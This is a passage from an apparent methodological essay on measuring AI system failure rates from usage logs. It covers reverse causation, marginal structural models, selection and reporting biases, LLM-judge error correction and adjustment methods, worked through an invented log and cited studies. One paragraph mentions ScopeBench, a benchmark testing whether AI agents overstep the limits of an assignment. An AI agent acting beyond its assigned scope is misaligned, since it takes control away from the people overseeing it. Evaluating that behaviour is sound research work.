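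A request for verification links the expertise rating and the success measure more directly. A user who tells Claude to run the tests may be rated as more expert, and the test results may provide the hard evidence required for verified success. Two users could get equally good code, but only the one who asked for tests would be recorded as a verified success. This can't fully explain why novices did worse, because they also did worse on partial success, which requires no hard evidence.

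The rating process alone could produce the gap between 15% and 30% only if the odds of a novice rating were about 2.4 times as high in sessions without verified success as in sessions with it. That is a large distortion, but a smaller one could still account for part of the gap.

Hitzig and colleagues checked their classifiers against data that the software records automatically. Over 90% of the sessions that the classifier labeled as creating or modifying code showed code changes. They also report that the classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions. These checks help show whether the classifiers describe transcripts accurately, but they provide little evidence about reverse causation, because a second model that reads the same finished transcript also has access to how the session ended. A more direct check would be to rate expertise from the user's first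 message alone, or from earlier sessions.

The control variables have a similar weakness. Claude assigned the type of work from the whole transcript, so it might have labeled a session as fixing when the session began as building something new and then went wrong. Comparing that session with other fixing sessions would adjust for part of what went wrong.

Time on the platform is a measure of experience that a session can't change once it has begun. According to The Decoder's account of Anthropic's March report on Claude use, experienced users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newcomers, and about 4 points more often after controls for task type, model, use case and country. The smaller gap doesn't show how much of the Claude Code result is an artefact, because time on the platform doesn't measure subject expertise and the two studies define success differently. Reverse causation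 also affects the comparison, because people who get good results are more likely to stay.

Hitzig and colleagues also looked at sessions that "hit trouble", meaning that the transcript showed strong signs of failure such as errors, failed tests, retries or an unhappy user. Experts reached verified success in 15% of their troubled sessions, and novices in 4% of theirs. Trouble is an intermediate step between expertise and success, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge in a note that selecting on it picks out different sessions for different users. Experts hit trouble less often, so when they do, the problem is probably harder. The average estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top. Harder problems should lower the experts' recovery rate, so this selection alone would make the gap between 15% and 4% too small. Comparing sessions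 of similar value reduces the problem only to the extent that value tracks difficulty.

The study reports other limits. Its data don't show whether anyone used the code afterwards, and they exclude automated use, a substantial share of activity. Sessions may also be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

### When an early error changes the next choice

Measuring conditions on arrival works less well for long sessions, because users keep making choices. Someone who sees an early error may switch to a stronger model or add context, and that choice affects later errors. The early error is then both a result of the first choice and a reason for the second:

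first model → early error → second model → final failure

The early error also affects final failure directly, because later steps build on what is already there. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 coding agents on 26 programming tasks whose requirements change over 5 to 15 rounds. Most of the agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they started each round from a correct reference solution than when they continued from their own earlier code. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which gives an agent that continues from its own code no credit for any round after its first failure.

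Hernán and Robins call this pattern treatment-confounder feedback, and ordinary regression cannot handle it well. The analyst has to adjust for the early error because it influences both the choice of the second model and the final outcome. But the first model also affects the outcome through the early error, so adjusting for the error removes part of the first model's effect from the estimate.

Suppose each of the 10,000 entries in the invented log is now a session of two steps, with new failure rates. Each session starts on a standard or a strong model, chosen by coin flip. An early error occurs in 40% of sessions that start on the standard model and 20% of those that start on the strong one. Users then choose the strong model for the second step in 80% of sessions with an early error and 20% of the others. After an early error, the session fails 50% of the time if the second model is standard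 and 30% if it is strong. Without an early error, those failure rates are 10% and 5%.

If every session used the standard model twice, 26% would fail (40% × 50% + 60% × 10%). If every session used the strong model twice, 10% would fail (20% × 30% + 80% × 5%). The strong model therefore prevents 16 failures per 100 sessions.

In the raw log, the strong model instead appears to increase failures. Of the sessions that used it twice, 17.5% failed, compared with 15.7% of those that used the standard model twice, because users mostly chose the strong model after something had gone wrong. Comparing sessions with the same early-error status correctly shows that the strong model reduces failures, but it puts the benefit at only 9.5 points because it leaves out the benefit of preventing early errors.

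Marginal structural models solve the problem by weighting each session by 1 divided by the probability of the choices its user made, given what had happened before each choice. Only 20% of users stay with the standard model after an early error, so each of their sessions counts five times, once for itself and four times for sessions whose users switched. The coin flip at the first step multiplies every session's weight by the same factor, which the table leaves out.

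| Model at both steps | Early error | Sessions | Failures | Weight | Weighted sessions | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | Yes | 400 | 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard | No | 2,400 | 240 | 1.25 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Strong | Yes | 800 | 240 | 1.25 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Strong | No | 800 | 40 | 5 | 4,000 | 200 |

After weighting, the failure rates are 26% for the standard model (1,300 of 5,000) and 10% for the strong one (500 of 5,000), which are the true values. Early errors no longer predict the second choice in the weighted data, so the analyst can leave them out of the regression and still estimate the full effect of the first choice.

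The regression on the weighted data is the marginal structural model itself. Let a₁ and a₂ be 1 if the strong model handles the first and second step, and 0 if the standard one does. With the sessions that changed models included, the average failure rate in percent is

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = 26 − 8a₁ − 11a₂ + 3a₁a₂

Using the strong model only at the first step saves 8 points, using it only at the second saves 11, and using it at both saves 16.

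Weighting also works with some hidden causes that bias ordinary adjustment. If unrecorded difficulty makes both early errors and final failures more likely, adjusting for the early error creates the same kind of bias as in the tool-error example. Weighting avoids this bias as long as users respond only to what the log records. If a user switches models because an answer looks subtly wrong, and the log doesn't record that suspicion, the weights will be wrong.

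The method also needs some users to make each choice in every situation. If everyone switched after an early error, the logs would contain no sessions from which to estimate what happens to users who stay. This requirement is harder to meet in long sessions because the weights for each choice are multiplied together. A session with ten choices in a row that each had a 20% probability would have a weight of almost 10 million, and its outcome could determine the whole estimate. Analysts often cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias.

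## Which tasks, users and failures enter the log

So far, the invented log has contained every request of interest and a correct label for every failure. Real logs are less complete because people choose which tasks to bring to an AI system, some stop using it, and many failures never get a label. A condition such as input length may influence all three, so each can introduce selection bias.

### Tasks that users hold back

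Appel and colleagues examined a million exchanges from Anthropic's API as well as conversations on Claude.ai. Claude also estimated how long each task would take a person working alone. In the API data, the success rate fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more.

METR gives every model the same set of software tasks and summarises a model's ability by the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the November 2025 data that Appel and colleagues used, this measure differs greatly between settings:

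| Setting | Task length at 50% success | Who chooses the tasks |
|---|---:|---|
| METR's benchmark | About 2 hours | METR |
| Anthropic's API | About 3.5 hours | API customers |
| Claude.ai | About 19 hours | Chatbot users |

The estimate that success falls to 50% at 19 hours comes from extending a straight line beyond the data. The average task on Claude.ai would have taken a person 3.1 hours, and 67% of tasks succeeded. If the line passes near that average, success falls by only about 1 percentage point for each extra hour. If it fell by 2 points an hour, it would reach 50% at about 12 hours, so anything that flattens the line slightly adds many hours to the estimate.

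Selection could hide some of the decline in success rates as tasks get longer. A long task takes more effort to set up, so people may bring one only if they expect it to work, whereas they may try a short one on a whim. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that if users avoid tasks they expect the model to fail, success rates will overstate its ability across all possible tasks.

The rival explanation is that users split long tasks into steps and correct errors along the way. Anthropic mentions both explanations in its summary of the findings. The API data give some support to the splitting explanation, because each API record is a single prompt and response, and only 49% of tasks succeeded. But computing and mathematical tasks were also more common on the API (52% versus 36%), and some API records come from the middle of a longer session.

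Splitting tasks into steps is a weaker explanation for the API's lead over METR's benchmark, since a single exchange leaves little room for correction. Selection probably contributes to that gap, and differences in measurement may too, because Anthropic's data cover many occupations and rely on Claude's own estimates. A cleaner test would give a model the same long tasks both in one message and in a conversation with a user. The result would matter to an operator, who can count on splitting to help with new tasks but can't count on users' past caution in choosing tasks.

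Selection can also hide progress. Suppose the 1,200 hard tasks with long inputs in the invented log are only half of those that users have, and users hold back the other 1,200, which would fail 70% of the time. The failure rate is 30% in the log but would be 50% across all 2,400 tasks. If a new model halves the failure rate on every task and users start bringing all of them, the logged rate will be 25%, a fall of only a sixth. Appel and colleagues warn that, for this reason, better models may not show better results in their data.

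METR (2026) encountered the opposite kind of selection in an experiment on developers' productivity that began in August 2025. The 57 developers submitted tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each one. In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part. AI would likely have helped most on the missing tasks, so METR believes it has probably underestimated the time AI saves.

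The estimates from METR's later study were also imprecise. AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had taken part in METR's earlier study, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier, but some selection existed before the cut. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, an online post by a participant in the earlier study, describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

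Randomization could not prevent this, because developers chose the tasks before the draw. The comparison is still fair for the tasks they submitted, but it no longer represents all their work. Tasks abandoned after the draw are a bigger problem, because they make the two groups differ. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish a task if the draw ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the slowest tasks, working without AI will look faster than it is.

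METR is considering several new designs. Giving developers fixed tasks would remove their choice of what to submit. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but more developers would refuse to join.

### Users who leave after a failure

People who get poor results may not come back, so a log can lose the users whom the system served worst. Kireyev's study of refusals gives some evidence of this. It produced precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4.

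The other six models showed no clear effect. The estimate for one of them, GPT-3.5-turbo, was a rise of 8.2 points, with a very wide margin of error. Kireyev attributes the rise to persistent users who retried the refused request. The same kind of failure can therefore reduce the number of requests in one log and increase it in another.

These results concern departures within a conversation, and Kireyev did not measure whether people stopped using the service. The paper cites a 2020 study by Li and colleagues on an earlier chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single error that kept the conversation from progressing, and 90% followed three or fewer. These percentages don't establish that errors caused people to leave, because users who stayed may have encountered just as many.

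The invented log can show how much departures might matter. Suppose the system never changes, and each of the log's 10,000 requests comes from a different user, who returns every month with a task of the same difficulty and input length. Half of the users whose request fails then leave for good.

| | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests | 10,000 | 7,576 |
| Failure rate, short inputs | 3.8% | 2.7% |
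| Failure rate, long inputs | 19.2% | 9.2% |
| Failure rate, all requests | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| Crude ratio, long to short | 5.1 | 3.4 |

The overall failure rate halves because users with hard tasks leave sooner. Hard tasks make up 60% of long inputs in the first month but 23% in the twelfth. An operator could easily mistake the lower failure rate for an improvement in the system.

Within each level of difficulty, long inputs still fail 1.5 times as often as short ones, so adjusting for difficulty would give the right answer here. It would give the wrong answer if the "hard" group mixed users whose tasks differ in difficulty. Users with the hardest tasks would leave first, and they would leave faster if their inputs were long. The remaining long inputs would increasingly come from users with the easier tasks in the group, and the ratio within the group would drift below 1.5. Epidemiologists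 call this depletion of susceptibles. An analyst can avoid it by comparing only each user's first request, since nobody has left by then, but the result will apply only to new users.

### Failures that nobody reports

Users may not complain about most failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The model identified a failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12%, the user reacted to the failure, and in the remaining 9%, the user reacted to some problems but missed others.

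The 79% is partly due to short conversations. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so there could be no complaint about the answer. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Some users must have noticed a bad answer and left. But if an operator relies on complaints to label failures, these failures go unlabeled whatever the reason for the user's silence.

The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude on 94% of failure labels in a sample of 10,000 conversations when both models worked from the same summary of each conversation's features. Agreement fell to 86% when they read the conversations themselves, and labels they agree on can still be wrong because both models can make the same mistake.

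Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user was present to react to the new answers. The fall in the failure rate is more informative, although the labels came from a model of the same generation as those it was judging.

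Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Programmers can often run the code they receive, and Potts and Sudhof suggest that they are also more inclined to object when the code is wrong. If an operator ranks domains by complaints, software may therefore look worse than domains where users can't easily check an answer.

### Two biases that partly cancel

Suppose users in the invented log report half of the failures on short inputs but only a fifth of those on long ones, perhaps because mistakes about a long document are harder to spot. Suppose also that nobody reports a successful response as a failure.

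| Requests | Reported failure rate, short inputs | Reported failure rate, long inputs | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 1.9% | 3.8% | 2.0 |
| Easy | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| Hard | 10.0% | 6.0% | 0.6 |

The crude ratio of 2.0 is fairly close to the true effect of 1.5. After adjusting for difficulty, the analyst gets 0.6 and concludes that long inputs prevent failures. This estimate is further from the truth than the crude ratio, even though the analyst measured difficulty perfectly and adjusted for it properly.

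The crude ratio is a product of three factors:

1.5 (effect of length) × 3.4 (mix of tasks) × 0.4 (uneven reporting) ≈ 2.0

The reporting factor is one fifth divided by one half, or 0.4. The mix of tasks makes long inputs look worse than they are, and uneven reporting makes them look better, so the two biases largely offset each other in the crude estimate. Correcting only one of them would make the estimate worse. Adjusting only for difficulty removes the factor of 3.4 and leaves 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, while correcting only the reporting would bring back the ratio of 5.1 from the complete labels. If both biases had pointed in the same direction, removing either one would have helped.

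An analyst can't assume that every added control brings an estimate closer to the truth. The direction of the remaining biases also matters, and to work it out the analyst needs to know how failures were labeled.

Low reporting does not by itself distort the ratio. If users reported 30% of failures for both short and long inputs, the adjusted ratio would still be 1.5, but long inputs would appear to add only 3 percentage points to the failure rate on hard tasks, instead of 10. A comparison over time likewise requires that the same share of failures be detected in each period. This would not hold if, for example, engineers built a detector only after failures had begun.

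### Collections that contain only reports

Some datasets contain reported failures but no successes. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 705 failures that people encountered while running or fine-tuning open models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. They started with all 5,302 issues (public reports and requests) on the models' official GitHub pages and narrowed them with a keyword search. Two researchers then reviewed the remaining issues by hand and kept those with a confirmed failure.

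Crashes made up 61.1% of the reported failures and incorrect output 33.9%. People are more likely to report a crash than a wrong answer, since a crash stops their work and usually produces an error message. The keywords, which included "error", "crash" and "exception", may also have favoured crashes. The true share of crashes among all failures could therefore be much lower.

The collection can't show which model family fails most often, because nobody counted the successful runs. It includes 449 Qwen failures and 86 DeepSeek failures, but Yu and colleagues say that these numbers reflect factors such as community size, release dates and popularity. GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) are no substitute for a count of runs. Dividing failures by the stars on each family's pages would make Qwen's rate about 25 times DeepSeek's, but that gap would reflect who bookmarks a page more than how the models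 perform.

Changes over time are hard to interpret too. Reported failures fell by 68% from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of maturity, but fewer people may have run Llama 3 or reported problems on that page. The number of reports about incorrect output fell by about a third, but their share of all reports rose from 14.0% to 29.4% because reports of crashes fell even more.

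In the invented log, user reports would include 152 failures with short inputs and about 77 with long ones. Two thirds of the reports would concern short inputs, although long inputs fail at a far higher rate. Turning these counts into rates requires the total number of requests at each length, just as calculating crash rates for self-driving cars requires the number of miles driven. Even then, uneven reporting would bias the rates.

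Report collections are better for learning what kinds of failure exist and how to diagnose them. Yu and colleagues found that most failures in all three families came from the user's software environment or configuration. Engineers can act on this finding without knowing how often each model fails, although failures that users didn't notice may have different causes.

### Failure labels set by a model

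An operator can avoid relying on complaints by having a language model judge every response. The judge will make mistakes, and these can distort a comparison if they are more common under one condition. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the standard equation. If p is the true failure rate, α the share of successes that the judge wrongly flags and β the share of failures that it misses, then

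recorded failure rate = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p)

Suppose a judge of the invented log finds 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes, whatever the input length. On hard tasks, it records failure rates of 22.0% for short inputs and 30.5% for long ones, a ratio of 1.4. On easy tasks, it records 6.7% and 7.6%, a ratio of 1.1. The ratio is lower on easy tasks because false alarms outnumber real failures there, which hides most of the effect of input length.

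False alarms matter more when failures are rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example, from content moderation, of a violation that occurs in 0.1% of cases. A model that flags 90% of violations and only 0.1% of acceptable items will be wrong about roughly half of the items it flags.

If the judge finds only 60% of the failures on long inputs, the recorded failure rates on hard tasks become 22.0% for short inputs and 21.5% for long ones, and those on easy tasks become 6.7% for both. The log then shows almost no effect of length, even though length actually raises the failure rate by half.

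Crayton shows that an automatic scorer can do well overall but raise far more false alarms under some prompts than others. In the study, six models answered 180 questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, under prompts that put different amounts of pressure on the model. The scorer then marked whether each answer made an unsupported claim. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases into one number with 1 as perfect, was 0.916. Its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

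With only 48 answers per prompt, chance could explain that spread. A comparison of 300 matched pairs of model and question provides stronger evidence. According to the scorer, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral prompt. According to the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The reference labels came from another language model and may be wrong, but a third model also gave 2.3 points.

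LLM judges seem to err more on long inputs in some tasks but not in others. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared judges with experts on six datasets of long documents written mostly by AI. They split each dataset into quarters by document length and tested four strong judges on each quarter. Accuracy generally fell with length on scientific surveys, long reasoning and one of the two sets of research reports. On the other set of reports, it peaked in the second quarter. It showed no consistent decline on creative writing or medical reviews.

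This study varied the length of the response, but an operator may want to know about the length of the request. The two lengths are related for a judge, which may have to read both the request and the response to decide whether an answer is right. But because the results are mixed, an operator can't assume that another system's error rate for long inputs applies to their own.

Judges can also struggle with specialised subjects. On the medical reviews, where a judge had to choose the better of two documents, average accuracy was 49.8%, about the same as guessing. In another case, about a chemistry simulation, a judge gave 9.26 to a response that people scored 5.87. The response was long and contained a lot of general background but very little about the user's problem. In some cases judges returned no verdict because the text exceeded their input limit or they refused to assess sensitive legal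 material. Chen and colleagues counted these cases as errors. An analyst who dropped them from a log would lose mostly long or sensitive requests.

Agreement between LLM judges and experts also varied widely in two reviews of healthcare studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement of 66% to 96% across 13 studies. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports 82% to 93% on structured tasks such as extracting information, and 64% to 79% on less structured ones such as judging summaries. The studies used different judges and standards, so the type of task may not explain the whole gap.

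Judges also tend to make more errors on harder items. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked seven models to rate the difficulty of classifying each item. For six of them, errors became steadily more common as the rating rose. The correlations were weak, between 0.18 and 0.31, partly because the models rated almost every item as easy. If harder tasks come with longer inputs, a judge may make more errors on long inputs even if length itself doesn't cause them.

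This problem may affect the task lengths from Claude.ai. Appel and colleagues checked their classifiers against a human researcher's ratings, but only on a small set of conversations in which users had sent feedback. They claim only that the measures point in the right direction. If Claude missed more failures on long tasks than on short ones, success would appear to decline more slowly with length than it really does, and the estimate of 19 hours would be too high.

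### Correcting labels with a random subsample

People can't read every response, but they can read a random sample and use it to correct the rest. The analyst first gives each response a known probability of selection. These probabilities can differ. For instance, people might read half of the responses that a judge flagged and a tenth of the others, but no response can have a probability of zero. Reviewers then label the selected responses without seeing the existing label. Finally, the analyst computes a corrected label for every response in the log:

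corrected label = L + (S / π)(H − L)

L is the existing label from a judge or user (1 for failure, 0 for success), H is the reviewer's label, π is the probability of selection, and S is 1 if a reviewer read the response and 0 if not. When a response is unread, the second term is zero and the existing label stands. Otherwise, the formula multiplies the reviewer's correction by 1/π, the same kind of weight that marginal structural models use.

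S/π averages 1 over all possible random samples, so the corrected label averages H. This holds however bad the judge is and however much its errors depend on input length. A better judge only makes the result more precise, because reviewers then find less to correct.

For example, on the hard tasks in the invented log, users reported half of the failures on short inputs and a fifth of those on long ones, and all their reports were correct. Reviewers read a random eighth of the unreported responses. The table shows the result if this sample contains exactly the expected number of failures.

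| Hard tasks | Short inputs | Long inputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests | 800 | 1,200 |
| Failures that users reported | 80 | 72 |
| Responses that nobody reported | 720 | 1,128 |
| Responses that reviewers read | 90 | 141 |
| Failures that reviewers found | 10 | 36 |
| Estimated failures | 80 + 8 × 10 = 160 | 72 + 8 × 36 = 360 |
| Estimated failure rate | 20% | 30% |

Reading 231 responses brings the ratio back to 1.5. An actual sample would contain a few more or fewer failures than expected, and this error alone gives a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 2.1. The estimate is imprecise, but it is no longer on the wrong side of 1, as the 0.6 was. For easy tasks with long inputs, an eighth of the unreported responses would contain only two or three failures, so reviewers would have to read many more responses to get a useful estimate. If users sometimes complain about good responses, reviewers also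 need to read a sample of the reported ones.

Several established methods use this idea. Verification-bias correction comes from medicine, where doctors often give the definitive test mainly to patients with a positive screening result. It weights each tested patient in the same way, using the probability of being tested. Prediction-powered inference takes the average model label and adds the average difference between human and model labels in a random sample. The formula does the same when every response has the same probability of selection. Design-based supervised learning allows unequal probabilities and uses the corrected labels as the outcome in a regression. The analyst can then adjust for difficulty without the problem that produced 0.6.

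The Rogan–Gladen correction instead estimates the judge's two error rates from a labelled sample and solves Crayton's equation for the true failure rate. Crayton tried it on two of the prompts, using 48 labelled answers for each, and got a corrected difference of 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Labelling all the matched answers directly gave 7.0 points. The correction moved the scorer's estimate of 11.3 points in the right direction, but the small sample made the result too uncertain to use. According to Crayton, reliably detecting a 10-point gap in false alarms would take about 292 answers per prompt that contain no unsupported claim.

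The judge's error rates must also apply to the requests being studied. If a judge makes more mistakes on long inputs, using one pair of error rates for the whole log will give the wrong correction for both long and short inputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version of this approach in which the judge's accuracy can vary between groups of outputs. The labelled sample has to represent each group, which a set of test cases chosen for convenience may not do.

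*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, shows why selection probabilities matter. An expert checked 50 runs that the judge had flagged for overstepping the limits and 50 that it had cleared. The expert agreed with 36 of the flags and all the clearances, so the judge had correctly cleared 50 of the 64 acceptable runs in the sample, or 78%. Flagged runs were less common in the full set, and weighting the sample to match it raised the figure to 90.5%.

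Human labels can be wrong too. One judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that reviewers' mistakes carry over into any estimate of a judge's accuracy. If reviewers also overlook more failures on long inputs, the corrected comparison will still make long inputs look too safe. Having several people label some of the same responses can reveal disagreement, but not mistakes they all make.

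A random subsample of the log can only correct the labels of logged responses. It contains no tasks that users held back and no later requests from people who left. To learn about those, an operator would have to ask users what they avoid, follow up with people who stopped using the system, or test the system on tasks chosen by someone other than its users.

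## Adjusting for measured differences

Even when failures are labeled correctly, long and short inputs still involve different tasks. Adjustment accounts for this by comparing requests with similar recorded characteristics, then averaging those comparisons over the target population. In the invented log of 10,000 requests, adjusting for difficulty reduces the crude ratio of 5.1 to the true 1.5. Real logs don't record difficulty, and this is the main weakness of most adjusted estimates.

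### What adjustment assumes

Let X stand for the characteristics that the analyst adjusts for. An adjusted estimate equals the causal effect under three assumptions:

- **All confounders measured.** Among requests with the same X, input length is unrelated to the potential outcomes Y(long) and Y(short). In the invented log, difficulty alone is enough. In a real log, X may omit something important, and the log can't show that it doesn't.
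- **Overlap.** Every kind of request occurs at both lengths, or 0 < P(long | X) < 1. This probability is called the propensity score. In the invented log it is 10% for easy tasks and 60% for hard ones.
- **A well-defined condition.** A request that arrived long has the outcome Y(long), whatever made it long. This can fail if an irrelevant attachment and a document that the task requires both make an input count as "long".

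D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, give the resulting formula, which in the notation used here is

E[Y(long) − Y(short)] = E[ E[Y | long, X] − E[Y | short, X] ]

The inner terms are failure rates that the log contains. The outer average runs over the values of X in the target population.

### Standardisation

Standardisation applies this formula directly. The analyst takes the failure rate for each combination of length and difficulty, and averages the rates using the same mix of tasks for both lengths. Easy tasks make up 80% of the invented log and hard ones 20%, so

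failure rate if all inputs were long = 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 30% = 8.4%

failure rate if all inputs were short = 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

Long inputs therefore raise the failure rate by 2.8 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.5. To estimate the effect on the requests that are currently long, the analyst would instead use their mix of 40% easy and 60% hard, which gives the rates of 19.2% and 12.8% calculated earlier.

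A linear regression with one column for length and one for difficulty gives a different answer, 4.6 points. It fits a single effect of length for all tasks, so its estimate is a weighted average of the 1 point on easy tasks and the 10 points on hard ones. Each group's weight is its size times its shares of long and short inputs, which is 8,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 720 for easy tasks and 2,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 480 for hard ones. Hard tasks therefore get 40% of the weight, twice their share of the log. The analyst can avoid this by letting the effect of length vary with difficulty and then averaging the predictions, which is again standardisation.

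Logistic regression can also mislead, because adjusting can change an odds ratio even when there is no confounding. If a condition is assigned by coin flip and raises the failure rate from 20% to 50% on easy tasks and from 50% to 80% on an equal number of hard ones, the odds ratio is 4 in each group but about 3.4 in the pooled data.

### Weighting by the inverse probability

The weights that marginal structural models use for a series of choices also work for a single condition, such as a request's length. Each request's weight is 1 divided by the probability of its actual length, given its difficulty.

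| Input length | Task difficulty | Requests | Probability of that length | Weight | Weighted requests | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long | Easy | 800 | 0.1 | 10 | 8,000 | 240 |
| Long | Hard | 1,200 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Short | Easy | 7,200 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 8,000 | 160 |
| Short | Hard | 800 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2,000 | 400 |

After weighting, the long-input and short-input groups each have 8,000 easy and 2,000 hard tasks, the same as the whole log. The failure rates are 8.4% (840 of 10,000) for long inputs and 5.6% (560 of 10,000) for short ones, the same as with standardisation.

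The two methods give exactly the same estimate here because the log has one confounder with two values. With dozens of columns, most combinations of values contain few requests or none, and the analyst needs a model to fill the gaps. Standardisation then relies on a model of failure, and weighting relies on a model of which requests are long, either of which can be wrong.

### Doubly robust estimation

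A doubly robust estimate uses both models and is right if either one is. Let m(X) be the predicted failure rate of a request if its input is long, and e(X) the predicted probability that its input is long. The analyst computes

m(X) + (T / e(X)) (Y − m(X))

for every request, where T is 1 for long inputs and 0 for short ones, and takes the average. The formula has the same structure as the one for correcting labels with a random subsample: a prediction for everyone, plus a weighted correction where the log contains the real outcome. A matching formula gives the failure rate for short inputs.

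In the invented log, a model of failure that ignores difficulty predicts a failure rate of 19.2% for every long input and 3.8% for every short one. A model of input length that ignores difficulty predicts a 20% chance that any input is long.

| Model of failure | Model of input length | Estimate if all long | Estimate if all short |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Uses difficulty | Uses difficulty | 8.4% | 5.6% |
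| Ignores difficulty | Uses difficulty | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Uses difficulty | Ignores difficulty | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Ignores difficulty | Ignores difficulty | 19.2% | 3.8% |

*LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) states the same property for its own estimator, which converges on the true effect if either model is correct. This protects against a badly chosen equation in one model, but not against a missing confounder. If the log has no measure of difficulty, neither model can adjust for it, and the analyst is left with the crude estimate.

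### Six months of experience with Claude

*Learning curves* estimates the gap in success between experienced users and newcomers, mentioned earlier, with a regression. Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months before the study week with everyone else. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

| Controls | Higher success rate of longer-standing users |
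|---|---:|
| None | About 5 points |
| Task and request cluster | About 3 points |
| Task, request cluster, model, use case and country | About 4 points |

The controls are fixed effects, so each category gets its own baseline success rate. The regression in the second row therefore compares new users with longer-standing ones within the same narrow kind of work, such as corporate financial analysis and valuation.

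Longer-standing users brought more work tasks, and their prompts took more years of education to understand. If such tasks were harder for Claude, the task controls should have widened the gap. The gap narrowed instead, which suggests that these users mostly brought kinds of tasks that Claude does well on. Some of the change could also come from weighting, since a fixed-effects regression gives extra weight to categories where the two groups are evenly mixed, just as the linear regression on the invented log gave extra weight to hard tasks.

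Anthropic says its controls rule out simple explanations, such as longer-standing users bringing different kinds of tasks. That claim seems fair for differences between task clusters. But the controls treat two company valuations as the same task, even though one may take a single formula and the other a full forecast.

Country is the easiest of the remaining controls to justify. It can affect both when people sign up and how well Claude serves them, and six months of using Claude will rarely change it. Use case is harder to justify. People with work tasks may have joined earlier, but people may also learn over time to use Claude for work.

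Model choice is the hardest to classify. Users may learn which model suits which task, which would make it an intermediate step:

time since sign-up → choice of model → success

If experience leads users to choose stronger models, controlling for the model removes part of the benefit of experience from the estimate. But technical people may both have joined early and prefer stronger models, in which case controlling for the model also removes some of the confounding. Model choice also depends on the task, as users pick Opus more often for better-paid work. If experience and task difficulty both lead people to Opus, comparing only Opus users can create a new association between the two.

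An analyst who wants to estimate the total effect of experience should not control for the model, and should look for better measures of the users' backgrounds instead. Estimating the effect of experience with the model held fixed requires controlling for the model and for everything that affects both model choice and success. If experience helped mainly through better model choices, adding the model should have lowered the estimate. The estimate rose by about a point, but the model was added together with use case and country, so these figures don't show which control raised it.

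None of the controls accounts for the users who left. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all new users succeed in 50% of their conversations and half in 80%, and that these rates never change. If 22% of the first group and 38% of the second are still active after six months, the remaining users have an average success rate of 69%, which is 4 points higher than the 65% for new users even though no user has improved.

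A single week of data also can't separate experience from the date of sign-up, because everyone with six months of experience joined at least six months earlier. Early adopters may have been more technical. The newest users may have been unusual too, since Anthropic notes that its Super Bowl advertisements had just brought in many first-time users. Anthropic also reports similar results under different definitions of long-standing users, but every definition still mixes experience with sign-up date. It acknowledges both survivorship and differences between cohorts, and expects to separate them from learning over time.

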